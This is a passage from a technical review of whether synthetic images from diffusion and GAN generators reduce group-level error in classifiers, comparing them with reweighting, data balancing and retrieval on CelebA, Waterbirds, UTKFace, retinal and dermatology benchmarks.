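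Neither test checks that a picture shows the group Chameleon requested. A rater asked to spot unrealistic pictures has no reason to flag a realistic picture of a white man, even if the request was for a Hispanic man. The picture would then enter the dataset with the wrong label.

### Later systems

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFix*, add this missing check. They look for attributes that are rare and error-prone, such as red hair in a dataset of celebrity faces, and edit real training photographs to add them. They keep an edited image only if a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, confirms that the edit worked and that the original label still applies. They found this necessary because, when asked for a sad, darker-skinned woman with red hair, a standard generator often drew a darker-skinned man with black hair. They report fewer errors on the rare attributes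 and no new errors elsewhere. But they used the same validation images to find the weak spots and to measure the improvement, so some of the gain could be luck. The vision-language model could also be worse at judging groups that are rare on the web.

*MedEqualizer* (Salarian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Chameleon to hospital records. It keeps the one-class support vector machine but replaces the human raters with a classifier meant to distinguish a batch of generated records from real ones. If the classifier succeeds too often, the program discards the batch. This partly provides the whole-set test that Chameleon lacked, because a batch of near-copies should be easy to spot. With one of the three generators, the number of groups within about 10% of their real share rose from 31 to 44. The paper leaves open whether a model trained on the records would make fairer predictions.

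Both systems need a record of who belongs to which group, which most datasets lack. *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data* (Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that works without labels. It measures how far each image's embedding lies from its 100 nearest neighbours. Images in sparse areas presumably show something the dataset has little of, so a diffusion model makes five variants of each of 500 such images. The network then trains on the enlarged set, and the process repeats with the new embeddings.

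The method skips the most isolated 1% of images, because many of those are damaged or too odd for the generator to vary faithfully. Choosing the most isolated images instead lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points. In one comparison, adding variants made with this method raised average accuracy to 41.5%, while adding held-back real images raised it to 40.7%, a difference within the usual variation between training runs.

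That is better than Chameleon's two thirds, but the tasks were recognising things like cars, flowers and pets, and the scores are averages over whole test sets. Nobody has shown that the gains extend to small groups of people. The rule about isolated images is a particular worry, since a group with only a handful of photographs could easily be part of the 1% that the method leaves out.

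## Does generating images beat reweighting or finding real ones? Tests on standard benchmarks

Researchers compare remedies for unequal error on a few shared benchmarks, usually by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the system does worst. A group is a combination of the class the system has to predict and an attribute that should make no difference. CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, is the usual benchmark for faces. The task is to tell whether someone has blond hair, and the attribute is sex, which gives four groups. Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the attribute is the background.

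Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) counted the training images in each group in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Their table appears to swap the names of the two kinds of bird, so this report switches them back.

| CelebA | Images | Waterbirds | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 22,880 | Land birds on land | 3,498 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | Land birds on water | 184 |
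| Other women | 71,629 | Water birds on land | 56 |
| Other men | 66,874 | Water birds on water | 1,057 |

With 1,387 pictures, blond men would pass most coverage thresholds, but only 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women. A model that labels every man "not blond" therefore classifies 98% of the men correctly while misclassifying all the blond men.

This kind of gap is a misleading correlation, and a developer can remove it without new pictures. Cutting every group to 1,387 photographs leaves 5,548 in which sex does not predict hair colour. Having too few images of a group is harder to fix, because rebalancing adds no new faces. Waterbirds has both problems, with only 56 images of water birds on land.

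### Adapting a generator to the dataset

Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, tried to break such correlations with Stable Diffusion. The unmodified model often failed to follow the prompt. More than half of the sample images they show of a "waterbird on land" contain water, even though they told the model to leave it out. The generated images were also too polished. Many Waterbirds images are visibly pasted together, so a classifier trained on the generated images is tested on images that look different.

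They compared two ways of adapting the generator. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the model's large tables of weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a table *W*, the adapted version is

W′ = W + BA

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the thin side is 16, the correction takes 32,000 numbers instead of a million, which makes fine-tuning cheap. Basu and colleagues trained one such correction for each group.

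DreamBooth teaches an image generator one subject, such as somebody's dog, from three to five photographs. It ties the subject to a made-up word, so that "photo of a V dog" produces that dog. A group such as blond men includes many different people, and when DreamBooth was trained on a whole group at once, it tended to produce a narrow range of faces. For girls in UTKFace, the face collection that Chameleon also used, the generated pictures covered few ages and backgrounds.

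The remedy was to split each group into clusters of similar images, using CLIP embeddings, and adapt a separate model to each cluster. The team used one cluster for about every 20 images in the smallest group, up to a maximum of 20, which gave three clusters for Waterbirds, five for UTKFace and 20 for CelebA. Some of the CelebA clusters turned out to contain older people, children or sportspeople. On UTKFace, clustering raised worst-group accuracy from 57.9% to 76.0%. On CelebA, it lowered the FID for blond men to 47, compared with 59 for plain DreamBooth and 92 for the unadapted generator.

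The team made 5,000 images per group and kept the 75% that scored highest. Half of the score was similarity to the class name, and half was similarity to the average embedding of the group's real images. Picking images at random instead lowered worst-group accuracy by about three points on each benchmark. However, scoring by similarity to the average embedding favours typical members of a group over unusual ones.

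### Why the generated images come first

Adding generated images to the real ones until the groups are equal can teach a network a shortcut that doesn't help with real photographs. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) illustrates this with CelebA, where balancing the men would take 65,487 generated pictures of blond men. Half of all the men would then be blond, but every generated man would be blond and 98% of the real men would not. Because generators leave traces that a network can detect, the network can learn that generated men are blond and real men aren't. The paper proves that if generated and real images differ at all, no choice of added images removes this problem entirely.

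Their solution is synthetic pretraining, in which the classifier trains first on a balanced set of generated images and then on real ones, never on both together. Basu and colleagues use the same two stages, but in the second they train only the last layer, which turns the network's features into a prediction. They freeze the rest because retraining the whole network on skewed real data could bring the bias back.

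Their tests support keeping the stages separate. On CelebA, mixing real photographs with a balanced set of generated ones gave a worst-group accuracy of 48.3%, about the same as using no generated images (47.8%), while training in two stages gave 84.1%. On Waterbirds, mixing gave 77.9% and two stages gave 88.1%. The two methods were nearly equal on UTKFace. Chameleon also mixed real and generated images, so this shortcut could explain part of its shortfall against real animal photographs.

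Most of the benefit comes from the first stage. Before training on any of the real photographs, the classifier reached 87.4% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA. The second stage added less than a point on each, but nine points on UTKFace.

### Results as the bias grows

Basu and colleagues ran every method twice, once on the usual training data and once on a version where 99.9% of the images fit the misleading pattern. In Waterbirds, that leaves about five images that don't fit it. In UTKFace, the task was to predict sex, and most of the females were adults while most of the males were children.

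The main comparison was with Group-DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which adjusts the groups' weights throughout training so that the group with the highest error counts for more. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first for the usual data and then for the 99.9% version.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 / 29.0 | 47.8 / 31.7 | 74.3 / 31.0 |
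| Group-DRO | 91.4 / 23.5 | 88.9 / 27.2 | 81.6 / 30.5 |
| *From Fake to Real* | 69.5 / 57.3 | 68.9 / 22.8 | 67.4 / 55.0 |
| Unadapted generator | 74.6 / 69.9 | 76.4 / 77.1 | 62.0 / 67.8 |
| LoRA | 86.5 / 61.5 | 82.3 / 73.5 | 68.6 / 64.5 |
| DreamBooth | 89.3 / 82.4 | 82.1 / 78.8 | 57.9 / 66.9 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1 / 84.2 | 84.1 / 81.8 | 76.0 / 60.5 |

On the usual data, Group-DRO beat every generative method on all three benchmarks without any extra images. Its performance collapsed at 99.9%, which makes sense because giving five photographs more weight mostly helps a network memorise them.

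The generative methods still worked well because they could generate images of the missing groups. With almost no images of blond men left to train on, Basu and colleagues prompted the models adapted to blond women to generate men. This worked well on CelebA and Waterbirds but badly on UTKFace, where the unadapted generator did best. Many of the UTKFace images meant to show girls were black and white, showed boys or looked nothing like the dataset. The filter didn't remove them because there were too few real images of girls to compute an average embedding, so it could only compare the generated images with the class name.

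The 99.9% comparison also isn't quite even, because Group-DRO used only the dataset, whereas Stable Diffusion had already learned from a huge number of web pictures, including pictures of blond men. The result shows that outside pictures help when a group is almost absent from the dataset, but not that those pictures have to be generated.

### Balancing the real data instead

Idrissi and colleagues had already found that simple remedies do well on these benchmarks. One was to sample images from each group equally often during training, which has the same aim as reweighting. Another was to discard images until every group was the size of the smallest, which leaves only 224 images in Waterbirds.

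| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, tuned | 85.5 | 79.7 |
| Drawing groups equally often | 87.6 | 84.3 |
| Discarding images | 89.1 | 85.6 |
| Group-DRO, tuned | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| Clustered DreamBooth (Basu and colleagues) | 88.1 | 84.1 |

Discarding 95% of the Waterbirds images did about as well as generating thousands of new ones. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a mathematical reason why discarding data can help a simple linear classifier. If extreme values are common enough in the data, training on all of it biases the classifier towards the misleading attribute, and cutting the groups to equal size removes that bias.

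The last row comes from a different study, and the comparison favours the other rows. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and picked the best using validation images with group labels, while Basu and colleagues used one fixed combination. Tuning has a large effect, as ordinary training scores 79.7% on CelebA in one study and 47.8% in the other. A developer who has group labels for a validation set should try tuning this way before generating any images.

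LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, later studied balancing by class alone, which needs no group labels. Drawing blond people more often raised worst-group accuracy at first, but in long training runs it fell back to where it would have been without balancing. They think the network overfits to the few blond men, whom it sees repeatedly. Stopping training early seems to prevent the drop.

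Discarding images avoided the problem on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds. Cutting the land birds to match the number of water birds also cuts the images of land birds on water, from 184 to about 56. Discarding some images and then repeating others did better on Waterbirds than either method alone.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining the last layer helps mainly when the images used for it are better balanced than the original training set. Basu and colleagues balanced their retraining images only by class, which is consistent with most of their improvement coming from the first stage of their method.

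The two kinds of remedy can also be combined. Qraitem and colleagues found that pretraining on synthetic images raised the worst-group accuracy of both oversampling and Group-DRO by 13 points, averaged over three datasets and biases of up to 99.9%. In one of Basu and colleagues' tests on CelebA, pretraining on generated images and then retraining the whole network on equal numbers of real ones reached 88.8%, the same as Group-DRO.

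The case for generated images is stronger when the dataset has no group labels. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) clusters the images within each class, adapts a single generator to all the clusters and generates more images of the rare ones. It then retrains the classifier's last layer on a second generated set, with equal numbers from each cluster. This gave 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, compared with 88.7% and 78.0% for the best earlier methods that used no group labels. However, average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.5% to 90.1%.

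Generating more images of each class without targeting rare clusters lowered worst-group accuracy by about three points on Waterbirds and half a point on CelebA.

Luo and colleagues also retrained the last layer with balanced real images for comparison. Real images scored higher than generated ones on Waterbirds (89.7% against 85.9%) but lower on CelebA (62.8% against 79.5%). I would not read much into the CelebA result, because they used the real images with a simplified version of the method. The full version, with balanced real images, scores 88.3% there.

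It is uncertain how far these results carry over to other datasets. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared 22 methods across benchmarks and found that the best one on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They suggest training a model with and without reweighting and comparing how well each version fits the worst group's test images. A large improvement from reweighting means the misleading correlation is the main difficulty, and they found one on CelebA but none on NICO++. If a developer runs the same check and reweighting barely helps, scores on CelebA and Waterbirds are a poor guide to which methods will help.

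### Retrieving real photographs

If adding outside pictures helps, a developer could also look for real ones. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues compared the two options in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024), using LAION-2B, the two billion captioned web pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. For each of five recognition tasks, they built one set by generating pictures of the classes and another by searching LAION-2B for them, by caption or by embedding. They filtered both sets the same way and used each to fine-tune a CLIP model.

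Retrieved images matched or beat generated ones on all five tasks. The widest gap was in recognising types of aircraft, where accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with 139,000 generated images and to 82.7% with the same number of retrieved ones. Matching 15,000 retrieved images took 500,000 generated ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set made the results worse.

Part of the reason is that the generator gets details wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated ones often didn't. To separate the effect of such mistakes from that of blur and other traces of the generator, Geng and colleagues ran the retrieved photographs partway through Stable Diffusion, which adds the traces but keeps most of the content. Training on these altered photographs lowered accuracy on aircraft, but it stayed well above the accuracy from fully generated images, so both the traces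 and the wrong details matter.

The study measured accuracy, not fairness. Aircraft names are easy to find in captions, but few captions mention a person's skin tone or age, so searching for a scarce group would be harder. Retrieval also requires access to the generator's training data, which most companies keep private. Basu and colleagues didn't test retrieved photographs. A direct test would be to search LAION-2B for blond men, pretrain on those pictures and see whether the classifier still reaches 82% when the bias is 99.9%.

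### Can a generator add information?

Geng and colleagues base their comparison on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let *X* be what members of a group really look like, *D* the generator's training pictures and *G* the pictures it makes. If the generator learned about *X* only through *D*, then

I(X; G) ≤ I(X; D)

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing *D* can lose information about the group but never add any. If the web has few pictures of older Black women, generating a million more doesn't change how much anyone knows about their faces.

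The inequality compares generated pictures with the generator's training data, not with the developer's dataset. A generator trained on billions of pictures can easily contain information that 4,795 bird pictures don't. This is why generated images could help so much at 99.9% bias, and why retrieved ones might help too.

Information can enter in other ways too. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, write mainly about language models, but their extension of the inequality is general. If an outside signal *S* helps to shape or select the output, the limit becomes

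I(X; G) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

where the last term is what *S* reveals about *X* beyond what *D* already does. A dermatologist who throws out wrong pictures of a rash would be such a signal. So would the photographs used to adapt a generator, although the developer already has those.

A different reply is that the theorem ignores limits on computation, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of a game and its own practice. The rules already determined the best moves in principle, but no real player could work them out directly. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of how much a learner with limited computation can extract from data, and show that processing the data can increase it. They add that a higher value doesn't guarantee better results on a particular task.

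For images, the equivalent would be recombination. A generator trained on many images of blond people and many of men can produce any number of blond men, in a form that a small classifier learns from easily. Geng and colleagues also think generated images are most likely to be useful for combinations missing from the training data. But recombination only works if the parts combine predictably. Blond hair looks much the same on men and women, but a rash can look quite different on dark skin, and a generator trained on few such images has little information about how it should look.

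Generated images do better in later results, though against weaker baselines than retrieval. *LoFT* (2025) guides a generator with a few real photographs per class, and models trained on its output beat models trained on those photographs alone. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) matched or passed earlier generative methods on ImageNet with 56 million fewer images. Its models also beat models trained on the real ImageNet photographs by up to 15% on two test sets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Those sets contain drawings and other artwork, which are included in the generator's web training data but mostly absent from ImageNet.

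Adapting the generator may matter more where the web has few relevant images to retrieve. Geng and colleagues cite a study that adapted Stable Diffusion with real medical images. A classifier trained on the generated images did better than one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION. For everyday photographs, another study they cite found that retrieved images still worked better than images from an adapted generator.

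## Photographs of skin and retina: adding patients with darker skin

Image generators were trained on few web pictures of disease on dark skin, and medical archives under-represent dark skin too. In ISIC, a large archive of skin cancer images, over 70% of the pictures show light skin and fewer than 8% show dark skin, according to *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias in Skin Cancer* (Shabu, Ansari and Aslam, 2026). Eye photographs raise a similar problem because the amount of pigment inside the eye varies between people and changes how the retina looks.

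### Diabetic eye disease in a group with no examples

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors grade it from 0 to 4 using a photograph and refer patients for treatment or follow-up at grade 2 or above. In *Addressing AI Bias in Retinal Disease Diagnostics*, Burlina, Joshi and colleagues (2020) tested how a classifier performs when its training data includes no referable cases from darker-skinned patients.

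They started from EyePACS, a public collection of 88,692 retinal photographs of 44,346 people. For training and validation, they used 10,660 diseased eyes (grade 2 or higher) and 5,330 healthy eyes from lighter-skinned patients, and 5,330 healthy eyes but no diseased ones from darker-skinned patients. The test set had 100 real photographs for each of the four combinations of skin tone and disease status.

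Every darker retina in the training data was therefore healthy, so the classifier could treat darker pigment as a sign of health. It detected only 35% of the diseased eyes of darker-skinned patients.

To supply the missing pictures, the team trained a generative adversarial network on the same training images. It turns a list of numbers, *w*, into a picture of a retina. They generated about 120,000 retinas and picked 10,660 that the original classifier judged to be diseased. A second network estimated from *w* the probability y(w) that a retina belonged to a darker-skinned person. The program then changed *w* in small steps,

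w_new = w − η ∇(1 − y(w))²

where ∇ is the direction in which the squared error grows fastest and η is the size of the step. Each step makes the retina look more like a darker-skinned person's. The team trained the second network only on healthy generated retinas, which should keep it from confusing pigment with disease. They also tried the reverse, starting from generated retinas that already looked darker and adding signs of disease.

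| Training data | Accuracy, lighter skin | Accuracy, darker skin | Diseased darker eyes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 73.0% | 60.5% | 35% |
| Plus diseased retinas made darker | 78.5% | 71.0% | 56% |
| Plus darker retinas given disease | 72.0% | 71.5% | 58% |

The abstract reports the last row, where the fairness gap shrinks from 12.5 points to 0.5. A developer who looked only at that gap would choose this row, but the middle row looks like the better classifier. Its accuracy is half a point lower on darker skin, which is one photograph out of 200, and 6.5 points higher on lighter skin. It also detected more disease in a larger set of 6,291 real diseased eyes from darker-skinned patients, identifying 52.6% of them, against 49.8% for the last row's method and 38.5% for the original classifier.

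With 200 test photographs per skin group, the 0.5-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of −8.3 to 9.3 points. The increase in detected cases is more certain because it also appears in the larger set. Even so, both improved classifiers missed more than 40% of the diseased eyes of patients with darker skin in the main test.

Burlina and colleagues used the 6,291 photographs only for testing. They didn't train a classifier on some of them for comparison, so we can't tell from the study how much of the benefit of real pictures the generated ones provided.

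If at least some images of diseased eyes are available, repeating them takes less work than generating new ones. *Augmenting a prognostic deep learning system for referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy* compared the two methods on a related task, predicting who would develop referable disease within two years. Models trained with extra generated cases did better than models trained with repeated real ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper also describes an earlier study of inherited retinal diseases in which generated images could fully replace real ones, but adding them to the real ones brought no significant gain.

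### Retinal colour and ethnicity

EyePACS had not published its patients' ethnicity, so the "darker-skinned" label in this experiment came from the retinal photographs. One clinician sorted 1,555 of them into lighter, darker and unclear, based on pigment, the width of the blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A network then labelled the rest, and its labels matched the clinician's 89% of the time.

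After the experiment, one of the people behind EyePACS told the team that about 5.4% of the people in the dataset were African American, and about 1.3% were African American with referable disease. The 6,291 diseased eyes labelled as darker make up 7% of the photographs, so most of them can't have come from African American patients. The others may have come from other patients with pigmented retinas, since the dataset includes people of Asian and Indigenous American descent, or the network may have mislabelled them.

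Later work makes the first explanation plausible. Rajesh and colleagues' retinal pigment score measures the background colour of a retina on a continuous scale, excluding the blood vessels and the optic disc. Average scores differ between ethnic groups, but the groups overlap widely. In the UK Biobank sample, every ethnic group had members in each fifth of the range, except that no Chinese participants were in the lightest fifth. After adjustment for skin colour, hair colour and other factors, Chinese participants' scores differed from white participants' by 1.49 standard deviations, compared with 1.15 for Black participants.

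The EyePACS experiment is best read as a result about pigmented retinas. That is still useful, because pigment is visible in the images the classifier uses. A developer could set coverage thresholds on the pigment score instead of ethnicity. However, scores from different cameras can't be compared directly, and Rajesh and colleagues have yet to test how well the score works on diseased retinas.

### What skin-type labels measure

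Skin studies mostly use the 1975 Fitzpatrick scale, which is based on how easily skin burns and tans. Photographs don't show this, so annotators go by colour. The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed with Google, grades colour directly. This suits photographs better, but lighting and disagreement between annotators still affect the labels, as in the audit of face datasets described earlier.

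Several of the studies below use Fitzpatrick 17k, a set of 16,577 photographs from two online dermatology atlases. Two to five annotators at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, judged the skin type in each photograph. *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (Sagers, Diao and colleagues, 2022) gives a label error rate of 3.4% relative to board-certified dermatologists. That figure probably refers to the diagnoses rather than the skin types, because people often disagree about skin tone. Nobody confirmed the diagnoses by biopsy, which makes them less reliable.

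Researchers usually merge neighbouring skin types into pairs (I–II, III–IV and V–VI), which makes borderline errors matter less but can hide poor results on the darkest skin. In the seven diseases that Sagers and colleagues selected, only 96 of the 347 pictures of types V and VI show type VI, so a method could fail on type VI and still score well on the pair.

Labelling errors also affect the generator. If some pictures labelled as type V really show type III, a generator conditioned on skin type will learn to draw type V too light, and the error may not show up in a test that uses the same labels.

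### Eight real photographs and 32 generated ones

In their 2022 study, Sagers and colleagues used DALL·E 2, the commercial generator behind Chameleon. They trained a classifier to tell seven skin diseases apart using only pictures of skin types I–II, then tested it on darker skin. For one disease at a time, they added eight real photographs of types V–VI to the training set. They then gave DALL·E 2 the same eight photographs, with prompts naming the disease, the body part and the skin tone, and added 32 of the resulting images. They selected these by hand, keeping about half of what DALL·E 2 produced.

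For each disease, the table shows the share of test pictures of skin types V–VI that the classifier got right. Neutrophilic dermatoses are inflammatory conditions in which a kind of white blood cell collects in the skin.

| Disease | Test pictures | Light skin only | Plus 8 real | Plus 8 real and 32 generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrophilic dermatoses | 37 | 24.3% | 59.4% | 67.5% |
| Psoriasis | 77 | 75.3% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
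| Squamous cell carcinoma | 55 | 54.5% | 61.8% | 69.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the eight real photographs. The generated images added three correct answers out of 37 for neutrophilic dermatoses, four out of 55 for squamous cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer) and none for psoriasis.

Generated pictures helped much more when the classifier was trained on dark skin and tested on light skin, adding between 14 and 30 points on top of the real photographs. DALL·E 2 may draw light skin better than dark skin. The dark-skin training set was also about a quarter of the size of the light-skin one (347 pictures against 1,284), which left more room to improve. The study can't separate these two explanations.

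The design also has a flaw that inflates the gains. The added pictures all showed the same disease, so every dark-skinned patient in the training data had, say, psoriasis. A network can then learn to predict psoriasis from dark skin alone, which raises its accuracy on pictures of psoriasis and lowers it on pictures of other diseases.

The appendix shows this happening. When the team added pictures of squamous cell carcinoma on light skin to a dark-skin training set, the classifier recognised 30.7% of basal cell carcinomas (another skin cancer) on light skin, down from 66.4%. The published results for all seven diseases add up to an overall accuracy on light skin of 32.4%, up only slightly from 31.0%, although accuracy for squamous cell carcinoma more than doubled.

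The same calculation for dark skin gives 53% before any additions, 57% after adding images of neutrophilic dermatoses, 56% after adding psoriasis and 52% after adding squamous cell carcinoma. These figures include the effect of the eight real photographs, so the generated ones can explain little of the change. A developer should add pictures of every disease at once, in realistic proportions, so that skin tone doesn't indicate the diagnosis.

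Sagers and colleagues also couldn't rule out that OpenAI had trained DALL·E 2 on some of the test pictures, which came from public websites.

### Where more generated images stop helping

In a larger study a year later, the team used Stable Diffusion to make 458,920 images from 4,355 real ones (Sagers, Diao and colleagues, 2023, *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models*). Some came from a text prompt alone. For others, the generator repainted the centre of a real photograph, or the centre and then the border.

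The main task was to tell nine skin diseases apart, where random guessing would be right 11% of the time. With 32 real photographs per disease, adding ten generated images for each real one raised accuracy by up to 13.2 percentage points. With 228 real photographs per disease, accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +2.0 points, depending on the generation method, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

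Training on 32 real photographs and 320 generated ones per disease gave an accuracy of 29.4%, while training on 64 real photographs gave 26.3%. Both scores are far too low for clinical use, and the difference between them could easily be chance. In this comparison, adding 320 generated images helped roughly as much as adding 32 real ones.

The team then tried 25, 50 and 75 generated images per real one. Going beyond ten sometimes helped, but no further gain was statistically significant. A likely reason is that the generated images lacked variety. Measured in CLIP embeddings, the distance between a fully repainted picture and its source photograph was about a third of the distance between two random real photographs. The images used to test the higher ratios came from text prompts, but the generator had still learned the diseases from a small set of photographs.

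For skin types, Sagers and colleagues switched to the Stanford Diverse Dermatology Images, 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The classifier had to separate malignant from benign conditions.

| Skin type | Without generated images | Best result with them |
|---|---|---|
| I–II | 73.1% | 80.0% |
| III–IV | 70.0% | 81.9% |
| V–VI | 76.9% | 84.4% |

These figures are weak evidence that generated images can fill a coverage gap, although they look encouraging. The dataset's makers had deliberately balanced it by skin type, and the darkest pair of skin types already had the highest accuracy. Each pair had only 32 test pictures, so one picture changes the accuracy by about three percentage points, and averaging over five training runs doesn't add any patients. If the test pictures had the same mix as the whole dataset, which is 74% benign, a program that called everything benign would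 score about as well as the classifiers in the first column. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the generated images helped to find more cancers.

According to the paper, only one comparison remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The two accuracies compared, 17.9% and 31.3%, are far too low for a two-way choice and seem to come from the nine-disease task. If so, none of the gains by skin type were significant after correction.

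### Using unlabelled images and sampling evenly

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, a team mostly at Google DeepMind, had far more data. Their 2024 paper, *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tested one method on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs. The method's main idea is that a generator, unlike an ordinary classifier, can learn from images that no expert has labelled.

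They train a diffusion model on labelled and unlabelled images together. For a labelled image, the model receives the diagnosis and sometimes an attribute such as sex or hospital. Where a label is missing, it receives zeros. The model can therefore learn what skin looks like from many photographs, and what melanoma looks like from the smaller number with a diagnosis.

They then choose what to generate. If p(y) is the share of diagnosis *y* in the real data and the attribute *a* has *k* possible values, the generated images follow

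p(y, a) = p(y) · 1/k.

Suppose 2% of the real pictures show melanoma and 90% of the patients are women. Among 10,000 generated pictures, 200 would show melanoma, 100 of them in women and 100 in men. The generated set would keep the overall disease rate but have equal numbers of women and men.

The formula also gives every group the same disease rate, which is reasonable for some attributes but not for skin tone and skin cancer. Sampling evenly over six skin types would put a sixth of the generated melanomas on type VI skin, a far larger share than doctors see in practice. Keeping each group's actual disease rate would avoid this, but it would also generate very few melanomas on dark skin.

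Finally, they train the classifier on a mixture. With α as the chance of drawing a real image, training minimises

α · L_real + (1 − α) · L_generated

where each *L* is the average error on that kind of image. They chose α separately for each task using validation data. The best mixtures were half generated for tissue slides, three quarters for skin and entirely generated for X-rays.

The groups in the tissue slide data were five hospitals, which stain their samples differently, and the task was to spot breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. At a hospital not included in the training data, generated images combined with random colour changes improved accuracy by 48.5% over a classifier trained with neither, but by 3.2% over one trained with colour changes alone. This implies that the colour changes, which take almost no computation, raised accuracy by about 44% on their own. Generated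 images helped more when two of the training hospitals had few labelled samples.

Ktena and colleagues trained on 201,055 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset and tested on X-rays from CheXpert and from a different source. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. On the other source, average AUC over five conditions rose by 5.2%, and the gap between men and women shrank by 44.6%. On CheXpert, the gap between racial groups shrank by 31.7%.

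The generator in that test received only the diagnosis, not the patient's sex or race, so the gaps can't have narrowed because someone added more women or more Black patients. A better explanation is that varied images made the classifier rely less on quirks of one hospital's scans, which is a different benefit from filling coverage gaps.

### Ktena and colleagues on skin

The skin classifier sorted photographs into 27 conditions, three of them cancers that the team classed as high-risk. Its labelled training photographs came from patients in Hawaii and California who had sent them in for remote diagnosis. The team tested it on photographs from more of these patients and on others from Australia and Colombia.

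The best-known results come from an experiment in which the team cut the under-represented sex to at most 100 training pictures and then generated images evenly for both sexes. The share of high-risk cancers that the classifier caught rose by 27.3% among the American patients and 63.5% among the Australian ones. These are relative gains, so a classifier that had caught 40 cancers in 100 would catch about 51 with the American gain and 65 with the Australian one. The gap between the sexes also narrowed in Australia.

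Part of the Australian gain may come from extra data, because the generator trained on unlabelled pictures from Australia and Colombia, which the comparison classifiers never used. Many hospitals have unlabelled pictures, so using them is reasonable, but it makes the effect of generation itself harder to isolate.

There is much less evidence on skin tone. Ktena and colleagues also reduced the training data by skin tone and report that generated images improved fairness or left it unchanged. They could test this only on the American patients, because the Australian and Colombian pictures had no skin-tone labels. The article describes the result in words, and the graphs are in a supplement. The 63.5% figure does not measure a gain for dark-skinned patients.

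Three dermatologists checked whether the generated pictures showed the right disease. Each rated 488 pictures covering eight conditions, first saying whether a picture was good enough to diagnose and then naming up to three conditions. They found half of the pictures good enough. Their first choice matched the intended disease 56% of the time, and any of their choices matched 68% of the time, compared with 54% and 67% for real photographs.

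This suggests that a usable generated picture is about as recognisable as a real one. The comparison isn't exact, because different dermatologists rated the real photographs, and their answers were checked against their colleagues' consensus rather than a prompt. The article also doesn't break down the ratings by skin tone, so a generator that drew eczema convincingly on light skin but poorly on dark skin could have produced the same averages.

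Ktena and colleagues found that the generated pictures tended to be textbook examples. Among more than 15,000 real training pictures, only five showed melanoma that experts had labelled with high confidence and agreement, while the generator could produce many clear cases. Clear examples probably help a classifier learn the usual signs of a disease but are less likely to teach it unusual forms. This matters if the usual form in the training data is how the disease looks on light skin.

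### Borrowing disease features from light skin

If an archive has almost no pictures of a disease on dark skin, researchers could try to generate them from pictures of light-skinned patients, keeping the disease and changing the skin tone. Wang, Chung and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Majority to Minority* on the seven diseases from the 2022 study by Sagers and colleagues.

They first teach Stable Diffusion a new word for each disease, a technique known as textual inversion. The generator itself stays fixed, and only the embedding *v* of the new word changes. Training looks for the *v* that minimises the average of

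‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, v)‖²

where z_t is a compressed version of a real picture of the disease with noise added up to step *t*, ε is that noise, and ε_θ is the generator's estimate of it. The better the word describes the disease, the more accurately the generator can tell noise from picture. They then use LoRA, the cheap form of fine-tuning that Basu and colleagues also used, to teach finer details.

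The generator starts from a real photograph, usually of light skin, and redraws it using a prompt for the same disease on dark skin. Wang and colleagues made five pictures for each real one and used them without filtering.

The table gives the accuracy of three standard networks on 291 real photographs of skin types V–VI. All three trained on 1,228 photographs of light skin. In the last two columns, the generator and the classifier were also given 56 photographs of dark skin, eight per disease.

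| Network | Light skin only | Plus generated | Light skin and 56 dark | Plus generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.6% | 58.1% | 58.8% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 49.4% | 56.5% | 50.3% | 61.3% |
| ViT-B-16 | 57.7% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 71.2% |

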